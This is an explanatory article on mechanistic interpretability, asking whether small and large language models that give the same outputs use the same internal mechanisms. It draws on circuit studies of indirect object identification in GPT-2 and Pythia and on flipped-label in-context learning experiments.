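# Same behaviour, different mechanism: how language models of different sizes produce the same outputs

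## What does it mean for two models to do the same thing in different ways?

Language models of different sizes often give the same answers to the same inputs, but they may not reach those answers by the same internal steps. Whether they do is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the inside of a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A model's scale is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives on a stated set of inputs, and its mechanism is the internal computation that causes that behaviour.

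Suppose two models are labelling film reviews. Each receives a prompt with several reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. Both models label the new review correctly, and they might never disagree on a thousand ordinary reviews. The first model relies on the meaning of the label words. It learned to associate praise with the word "positive" during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and this existing association (a semantic prior) determines its answer almost regardless of the examples. The second model relies on the pattern in the prompt. It answers "positive" because that word followed similar reviews earlier in the prompt, and it would have used any other word in that position the same way. Doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

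### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers that each revise them. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

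Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For a given token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and on each earlier one, then passes on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP processes each position separately. It projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mainly routing and combining information across tokens, and MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving facts.

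Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector and do not overwrite it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token, leaving out some technical details, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads and f(l) is the output of its MLP. The running vector h is the residual stream. After the last layer it equals the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added on the way. This makes it possible to single out a component, a part of the network such as a head or an MLP layer, and to remove or replace its contribution. It also means that a later layer reads a sum, whichever earlier head supplied a given term, so the design of a transformer does not fix which head has to do which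 job.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers disrupt the rest of the network. In a simple example from Rai and colleagues, the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the name is split into tokens, should continue with "urs". A previous-token head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". When the second "D" arrives, an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of "urs". The circuit consists of the two heads and the connection between them.

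To compare mechanisms across scale, researchers want models that differ in little besides size. They usually use a family of models, a series that one developer trains to the same general design in several sizes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses Pythia, an open family whose members share their training data and include models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott identifies an individual model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. A family like Pythia holds the data fixed, but its larger members generally have more layers as well as wider vectors, and even two models of the same size can differ because training began from different random numbers. A difference between a small model and a large one may therefore not be an effect of scale.

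### What each method establishes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. For the film reviews, they could record the residual stream at layer 10 for several thousand reviews, train the probe to separate praise from criticism, and test it on new reviews. High accuracy would show that layer 10 contains this information in a form the probe can use, though later layers might not use it.

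*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a stricter test, amnesic probing, in which researchers erase the information that the probe found and then check whether the behaviour gets worse. A probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information for the task. The result is hard to interpret unless the erasure removes all of the target property and leaves unrelated information intact. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which concerns image models, warns that, conversely, part of a network can influence the output even where a probe recovers little from it.

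A probe can show that information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers disable a component and measure how much the behaviour degrades. They can set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or with its output on some other input. If the labels go wrong, that suggests the behaviour needed the component. However, Rai and colleagues point out that zero may be unlike any value that occurred in training, so the damage may come from the unusual value itself. An ablation that does no harm is also ambiguous. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one may leave the answer intact even though the model normally uses both.

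Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and tests whether the output shifts toward that input's output. Rai and colleagues explain it with two prompts. On "The capital city of France is" the model gives "Paris", and the researchers store every component's activation. On "The capital city of Italy is" it gives "Rome". They then rerun the Italy prompt with one component's stored activation from the France run. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that component alone is enough to partly restore the France answer. Inserting an Italy activation into the France run tests whether "Paris" depends on the component.

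If a probe reads sentiment more accurately from a large model than from a small one, the large model may hold that information in a more accessible form. The two models could still use the same mechanism to label reviews, and finding out whether they do requires interventions in both.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose researchers have used interventions to identify what causes the same behaviour in a small model and a large one. The two mechanisms may still differ in several ways, and published claims that "the mechanism changes with scale" can refer to any of them.

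| Kind of change | What differs between the models | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Other heads or layers do the same computation | The head that copies a name is in layer 5 of one model and layer 20 of the other |
| Concentration | More or fewer components share the same computation | One head copies the name in one model; six heads each contribute a part in the other |
| Representation | The models store the same information in another form | One model stores praise for acting and praise for plot along separate directions; the other has one direction for praise of any kind |
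| Algorithm | The steps from input to output differ | One model labels a review by the meaning of the label words; the other by the pattern of the examples |

In the row on representation, a direction is a vector in the space of possible activations. A direction represents a property, such as praise, linearly if moving an activation along it corresponds to more or less of that property.

The term mechanism shift covers changes in representation and algorithm between model sizes while the behaviour stays the same. It does not cover changes in location or concentration, because an explanation of how a model copies a name still holds when the copying head moves to another layer or when six heads share the work. Only the list of parts needs revision. Some changes in location are also trivial. As Trott notes, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the second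 head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. Equivalent layers also have higher numbers in deeper models, so researchers often compare relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

Representation and algorithm are harder to separate. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats the study of each as a separate kind of interpretation. Barez and colleagues draw a similar line between two forms of universality. Under weak universality, independently trained models share algorithms but may encode them in different representations, while strong universality requires the representations to converge too. In a given case, though, changing one can require changing the other. A model with separate directions for praise of acting and praise of plot has to combine them before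 it can give a single verdict, a step that a model with one direction for praise does not need.

### The level of description

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to networks. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how weights and units carry these out. In these terms, two models with the same behaviour agree at the computational level, a mechanism shift is a difference at the algorithmic level, and changes of location and concentration are differences at the implementation level. Under the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's strict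 standard for sameness, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes, two systems are strongly equivalent only if they compute the same function by the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. Two models can use the same algorithm in entirely different places. If both continue "Mr D" using a previous-token head and an induction head, they share an algorithm, even if no head in one has the same layer and number as its counterpart in the other. Trott's minimal standard for calling two circuits the same is that their components perform the same function, wherever they are.

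Whether two algorithms are the same depends on the level of detail used to describe them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. For n = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 qualifies and 1, 2, 2 does not. A network can sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3. It can also check for duplicates, because n numbers chosen from 1 to n must include every number if none repeats. These are different algorithms on almost any view. But a network can also sort in descending order and compare the result with 3, 2, 1. Whether that is a third algorithm or a variant of the first depends on how finely one describes the steps. Sun and Toneva therefore use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that defining equivalence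 without choosing a level leads to pathological results.

A claim of a mechanism shift between models is informative only if it states the level of description, and that level is neither too coarse nor too fine. Nearly every competent model has the same mechanism if the description is just "it recognises praise", and no two separately trained models do if the description covers individual weights, even when they are the same size and from the same family.

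### Agreement on which inputs?

Whether two models produce the same outputs depends on which inputs are compared. They might agree on every possible input, which researchers can verify for very small networks with few inputs. Even then, the models may compute those outputs differently. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A model could compute it as "at least one, and not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures give the same output for all four combinations of inputs but produce different intermediate results.

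In practice, two full-sized language models with different mechanisms are likely to agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on diagnostic ones, which researchers design so that different mechanisms give different answers. For the film reviews, swapping the two labels in the prompt's examples would distinguish the model that relies on word meaning from the one that follows the pattern. Such a disagreement is good but not conclusive evidence that the mechanisms differ, because an unusual prompt may trigger a computation that the model does not use on ordinary prompts. To rule this out, researchers also have to intervene on the models' internal computations while they process ordinary prompts.

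A capability that only the larger model has falls outside this subject. If a large model can label reviews in Finnish and a small one only guesses, they share no behaviour on Finnish reviews that two mechanisms could produce. Such gaps are easy to confuse with diagnostic splits because the same pair of models can fit either description. If the two film-review models are judged only on swapped labels, one fails at the task, which makes the difference a capability gap. But both succeed on ordinary prompts, so we can ask how each does so.

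Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as the study of its input–output pairs on a finite test set. For a language model, that set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. A model that uses a general rule and one that uses a shortcut can therefore give the same outputs on every tested prompt, even if the shortcut fails on others. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats an example from Guest and Martin of two clocks that look identical from outside, one digital and one analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock has no reason to conclude that the other is digital too.

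Because large models take more resources to analyse, much of the detailed interpretability work concerns small ones. Sun and Toneva describe the hope behind this work, that an analysis of a small model also explains a large one if the two share an interpretation. A mechanism shift between the two would make that inference wrong without showing up in the test scores. Analysing both models does not settle everything either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a single model can contain several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour with little overlap. Circuits from two different models may therefore differ no more than two circuits from the same model.

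## Which mechanisms stay the same as models grow?

To judge whether a mechanism changes with scale, we need to know how much mechanisms vary between models in general. A difference between a small model and a large one would be weak evidence of an effect of size if mechanisms varied freely from one model to the next, but would need an explanation if they mostly stayed the same. The evidence comes from a few simple tasks, and researchers have studied one of them, which involves two names, far more closely than the rest.

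### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

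The logit difference measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting all the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the indirect object, "Mary", minus the score of the subject, "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the indirect object scored higher than the subject in 99.3% of them.

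A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does much the same with 26 heads:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it stood. Induction heads get the same information by a longer route, through the record that a previous-token head left at the word "went".
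2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the information about the repetition and pass it to the heads of the next step.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the end of the prompt, attend to earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the prediction. The S-inhibition signal turns them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

In GPT-2 small, another group of heads attends to names as the name movers do but lowers their scores, including that of the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, and later researchers call them copy-suppression heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from giving a wrong answer a high probability.

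To trace the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along its direct path to a chosen later component. They took the replacement output from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads this way, the name movers attended more to "John". They also tested whether name movers copy the names they attend to. When a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

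The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Both affect the name movers, and the position signal has the larger effect.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it was replaced by its average output. It is still incomplete, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal reduced the circuit's performance much more than the full model's. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not move the name took over. This complicates comparisons across scale, since a head that looks new in a larger model may have had an inactive counterpart in the smaller one.

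Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again acted directly on the output, but some of them attended to neither name, which suggested that the larger model worked in a more complicated way.

### The same three steps in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied which mechanisms stay the same across the Pythia family of models, using four tasks that even small models can do. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points over 300 billion tokens of training.

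| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 0.72 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 0.72 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 0.6 |

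They tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest, with 70 million, finished training at about the same level on each task, so this is a fair case of one behaviour at many sizes. For IOI, however, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small does not solve the task, and that the smallest models in its comparison that solve it reliably have about 1 billion active parameters. In its test of GPT-2 small, the indirect object outscored the subject in only 57% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Sampling noise cannot explain such a gap, so the prompts or the scoring probably differ.

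Tigges and colleagues then looked for circuits in the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the two largest because of the computation required. Because patching every connection separately would have been too slow, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They kept the highest-scoring connections and searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

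The relevant heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads formed over the same period, though at varying speeds and strengths. The mid-sized models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it at a pace closer to the 160-million model's.

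Tigges and colleagues separately tested whether the models use the same algorithm for IOI, since similar timing does not establish this. They reverse-engineered the circuit of Pythia-160M at the end of training and found the three steps described above. They then scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the heads of the known types by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. The score for the S-inhibition step would drop if a larger model used an unfamiliar kind of head to direct its name movers.

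The scores cover the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many checkpoints, but exclude Pythia-70M because it never learns the task. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output. Scores for the two earlier steps were generally above 50%, and no model's scores dropped suddenly.

This is good evidence that models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 17 use the same algorithm. The evidence is weaker for the early steps than for the last one. A score of 50% means that heads of no known type account for half the effect, and the tests for each type were not equally strict. An S-inhibition head had to pass a causal test, in which removing its position signal shifted the name movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject. Tigges and colleagues classed a head as detecting the repeated name if its induction or duplicate-token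 score was above average, and confirmed this by inspecting its attention patterns and behaviour.

### What did change

The heads that perform a given function changed during training even within a single model. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at around 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", was in layer 5 for most of training. It lost that function near the end, just as a head in layer 11 began to perform it more strongly. Performance held steady through these changes. So when a function is in different places in models of two sizes, size need not be the cause.

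Circuits also tended to be larger in larger models, as the correlations in the table show. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as the same roles being spread across more heads. The correlations are based on only a handful of models, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 may mean little. Larger models also have more heads available to share a role.

Training can also spread out a computation without any change in model size. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, and kept training them long after they had mastered the task. The number of activation-space dimensions involved in the task grew from about 15 to 50. The number sufficient to do the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to destroy the ability rose steeply. The growth stopped when Schiffman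 switched off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

The one qualitative exception in Pythia is that the 160-million-parameter model uses no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones do. In GPT-2 small, induction heads and duplicate-token heads both detect the repeated name, so the smaller Pythia model seems to rely on induction heads alone for this step, while the larger models use both types. At the level of the three steps, this is another change of concentration. At a finer level, it is a small change of algorithm, because duplicate-token heads match two identical tokens directly, while induction heads use information written by a previous-token head.

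The copy-suppression heads have different effects in different model families. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help the model predict it, because both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often. A researcher who compared only GPT-2 small with Pythia-2.8B could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of scale.

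### Are the tasks too easy?

Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family, and only tasks that small models can do. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

A study of unchanged behaviour has to use tasks that the smallest model in the comparison can already do, and those are mostly simple. If a simple task has only one workable solution, finding the same algorithm at every size reveals more about the task than about scaling.

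IOI has more than one solution, though. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer network with two specialised attention heads that solves the task perfectly when all the sentences follow a fixed template. Its circuit adds the two heads' outputs together, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small uses 26 heads. So the task alone does not force a model to learn the three-step circuit. Pretraining on ordinary text may favour that circuit, because models will learn induction heads anyway to predict many kinds of repetition. The Pythia models' shared algorithm could be due as much to their common training text as to anything about model size.

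Models could also share the three-step circuit but differ in ways that the scores of Tigges and colleagues don't measure. A larger model could rely more on which name is repeated and less on its position, and the circuit diagram would look the same. Diagnostic sentences might reveal this. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, so that both names were duplicates, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When they mentioned John again instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. A larger model that made far fewer errors when both names were duplicates would be worth checking for a different algorithm.

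A circuit's score also depends on the sentence template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using sentences with one ordering of two names, scored 0.96 on such sentences and 0.67 on sentences with three people.

### When a head forms, and where

A comparison across sizes is easier to interpret with a second comparison beside it, between models of the same size that began from different random numbers. Trott made both for 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit have this pattern. The study covers nine training runs (random seeds) of each of four Pythia sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of n tokens, Trott scored head h by its average attention to the preceding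 token,

R(h) = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention that the head directs from token i to token j. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

In almost every run, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. Scale had a modest effect, with larger models developing the attention slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

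Position was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although the runs differed only in random seed. Across model sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but not at a consistent relative depth. A claim that scale moves a component should therefore rest on a shift larger than the variation between seeds at a fixed size.

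Trott defined the heads by their attention pattern and did not test whether they contribute to the models' predictions. The heads are probably useful in every model, but the results do not show that they have the same causal role in each.

### Comparing numbers in three families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared models from different developers on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They tested four Qwen models from Alibaba, one Llama 3 model from Meta and one Gemma 2 model from Google, all with at least 98% accuracy. They swapped the two numbers to turn a "Yes" prompt into a "No" prompt, then patched single attention heads from the first into the second. A score of 1 would mean one head completely restores the "Yes" answer.

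| Model | Score of strongest head | Score of runner-up | Relative depth of strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two key heads produce a signal for "greater than". True and false comparisons were mixed together just before the layer with these heads and separate just after it, when measured along the two directions in which the residual stream varied most. Adding or subtracting the main direction of a key head's output shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, and often reversed the answer. The 1.7B and 3B models had two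 key heads and the 4B and 7B models had one, which may again be a change in how concentrated the mechanism is.

The key heads play a similar part in all four Qwen models, but how they receive their information is much less clear in the 7B and 4B models. The strongest connection measured between two heads had an effect of 0.40 in the 1.7B model and 0.15 in the 3B, but only 0.06 in the 7B and 0.02 in the 4B.

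In Llama and Gemma, the true and false comparisons are already separate some layers before the strongest head, by layer 13 of 32 in Llama and partly by layer 18 of 42 in Gemma, so that head seems to amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues say that no head stands out sharply in either model and infer that the computation is spread over many heads. Their scores support this for Gemma, but in Llama the strongest head is 2.6 times as strong as the second strongest, a wider margin than in any of the Qwen models.

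The Qwen side of the contrast is also in some doubt, because a plot of the two main directions would miss a signal that lies along a direction in which the activations vary little. A probe trained on the earlier layers would better test whether the key heads create the signal.

The experiments establish only that the signal appears at a different depth and, in Gemma at least, is less concentrated. In their abstract, Bhardia and colleagues present these differences as evidence against universal mechanisms. But they did not trace the circuits in Llama and Gemma because they found no clear set of heads to start from, so nothing yet shows that these models compare numbers by different steps. The first digit usually decides the answer, and patching it in either number had an effect in all six models.

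The comparison also cannot separate the effect of model family from that of size. Llama and Gemma are the two largest models, and the only two that the study labels as instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. Separating these factors would require testing several sizes from each family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines that question using IOI in two architecture families.

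An earlier study, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), examined heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next. In models of different architectures and sizes, these heads relied on a common set of "mod 10" features, which represent a number by its last digit (its remainder after division by ten). The models therefore shared a representation, which is a stronger result than finding heads that do the same job.

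### Models too large for a full circuit

Pythia-2.8B is small by current standards, and tracing individual heads becomes demanding in larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied the approach to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the model knows the answer's text. Activation patching and related methods still worked, identifying a small set of heads and MLPs that act on the output. Some of these "correct letter" heads seemed to represent the answer's position in the list (first, second and so on), but this explained only part of what the heads did when random labels replaced the usual letters. The study didn't compare Chinchilla with a smaller model, so it shows that the methods work on a large model but not whether the mechanism is the same in a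 small one.

To study larger models, Schiffman looks for an algorithmic core instead of analysing individual attention heads. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in activation space that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. For a given layer, let the matrix H hold the activations on many prompts and the matrix J the sensitivity of the task's output to each activation. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ then ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly the output responds. Schiffman keeps the top few directions and tests them by intervention. The six models range from GPT-2 small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and include Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

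In each model, the core of the mechanism for subject–verb agreement was a single direction in the activations. Reversing the activations along this direction made the models choose the wrong verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The prompts' positions along the direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the three GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

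IOI needed cores at two places, the repeated name and the end of the prompt, the same positions where the heads in GPT-2 small act. The first core lay at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50 and the second at 0.72 to 0.88. Reversing either made the models give the wrong name, and removing both lowered performance towards chance. Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough for the task, but Schiffman had to remove between 16 and 143 to disable it, so there is redundancy here too.

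The two cores are also related in a similar way in each model. When Schiffman altered the repeated name's core, a linear map from the first core predicted on average 77% of the change in the second. A map taken from a different model still predicted 60% after the two models' activations were aligned.

The six models differ in architecture, training data and tokenisation as well as size. This would be a serious flaw in a claim that scale changes a mechanism, but it matters much less for a finding of similarity, which held despite these differences. Together with the Pythia results, this finding makes it likely that the later part of the IOI algorithm, from marking the repeated name to choosing the other one, persists in models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

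The evidence for the earlier part of the mechanism, which detects the repeated name, covers only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A core shows where a model stores the fact that a name has occurred twice, and that later computation uses this fact, but not how the model detects the repetition. A 32-billion-parameter model could detect it by a method that no Pythia model uses, and its cores would still pass all of these tests.

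## Why do larger models follow flipped labels when smaller ones do not?

The evidence suggests that models of many sizes use the same algorithm for indirect object identification. But when a model labels texts from examples, it can rely on either its semantic prior or the pattern of the examples, as the two imagined film-review models showed. To find out which one a real model relies on, researchers flip the labels in the examples so that the two conflict.

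### The flipped-label test

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a Google study that other papers cite as Wei et al. Its models are now several generations old, but most later work on the question starts from its results.

The study covers five model families. OpenAI's are GPT-3, in four sizes from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters; InstructGPT, which was further trained to follow instructions; and Codex, which was trained on computer code. Google's are PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. The seven classification tasks covered film reviews, financial news, subjective and objective sentences, question types, duplicate questions, hate speech, and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The flipping test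 left out the question-type task because it has six classes and no obvious way to swap them. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, and each dataset supplied 100 test items.

Lu and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in the examples, changing "positive" to "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flips keeps its accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%, the level of random guessing, and would reach 0% if it followed them perfectly.

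The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, the most advanced InstructGPT model in the study, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all labels flipped. PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed and seldom dropped below chance. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale. On the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, however, accuracy dropped in every model, including the smallest.

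### Why ordinary accuracy hides the difference

A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how two models could behave alike until someone flips the labels. Suppose a model follows its semantic prior with probability w and the pattern of the examples with probability 1 − w, and that each route is right 90.3% of the time when the labels are correct. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts is

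0.903w + 0.903(1 − w) = 0.903

whatever the value of w. When all the labels are flipped, the prior still leads to the true label 90.3% of the time, but the examples lead to it only 9.7% of the time. The accuracy becomes

0.903w + 0.097(1 − w)

and a score of 22.5% implies that w is about 0.16. A model with w = 1, which ignores the examples' labels completely, would score 90.3% on both kinds of prompt. No number of ordinary test items would separate the two models.

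Other mechanisms would produce the same score, so the value 0.16 does not measure anything inside text-davinci-002. The model might always use the examples, but less accurately when they contradict the meaning of the words, and would then follow the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. Or it might follow its prior on some reviews and the examples on others.

Both routes might instead add to the scores of the two labels, with the model giving the label with the higher total. A gradual change inside the model could then cause a sudden change in behaviour. If the prior adds 2.0 to the score of "positive" and the flipped examples add 1.9 to the score of "negative", the model answers "positive". If the examples add 2.1, it answers "negative", even though neither route has changed much.

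The flipped-label test is therefore behavioural evidence that large and small models balance two routes differently. It does not locate a circuit for either route, or show whether a small model lacks the second route or has it but follows the first when they conflict. If the small model lacks the second route, the large model uses a different algorithm. If the route is present but weaker, both models use the same algorithms and differ in how much each algorithm contributes.

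### Labels without meaning

The study's other main test helps separate these possibilities. Lu and colleagues replaced the label words with unrelated ones, so that "negative" became "foo" and "positive" became "bar". Because the new labels' meanings don't help, a model can only succeed by learning from the examples which word goes with which kind of text.

Small models usually lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels changed from meaningful words to "foo" and "bar". With these new labels and eight examples per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance on textual entailment, while PaLM-540B was well above it. On hate speech, the two smaller Codex models were near chance and the largest scored above 80%. On these tasks, the small models do seem unable to learn from the examples what the new labels mean.

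The results were different for film reviews. In order of assumed size, four InstructGPT models scored 80%, 91%, 94% and 93% with "foo" and "bar" as labels, so even the smallest could learn the mapping from the examples. Lu and colleagues report that the third model, text-curie-001, did 74 percentage points worse with flipped labels, or roughly 20%. It could learn which label went with which reviews, but it rarely did so when the label words already had the opposite meaning. On this task, then, the models differ at least partly in how much weight they give to the examples relative to the usual meanings of the labels.

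Lu and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt. They normally introduced each text with "Input" and each label with "Output". When they switched to task-related words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" but kept "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was almost unaffected. They suggest that task-related words make a small model more likely to rely on its prior.

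Two control experiments support the idea that the large models learn the mapping. The largest Codex model did about equally well when the labels were numbers, letters or fruit names. But when Lu and colleagues replaced every word in the texts with another random word, even the largest models fell to chance on almost every dataset, so they weren't solving the task from the format of the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the example-based route also differs between sizes. Lu and colleagues took the examples from one collection of film reviews and the test reviews from another. The smallest InstructGPT model's accuracy dropped from 80% to 54%, or to 44% when the collections were swapped, while text-davinci-001 stayed at 92% or 93%. The small model may have matched each new review to examples with similar wording, while the large one may have connected "foo" and "bar" to negative and positive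 reviews in general. That would mean the models use different algorithms, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm it.

### Is parameter count the cause?

The PaLM models provide the best evidence for an effect of scale, because they share their training data and protocol. The evidence from the OpenAI models is weaker because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Lu and colleagues assumed their size order from their names. The study's largest reported drop was in text-davinci-002, one of the models of unknown size.

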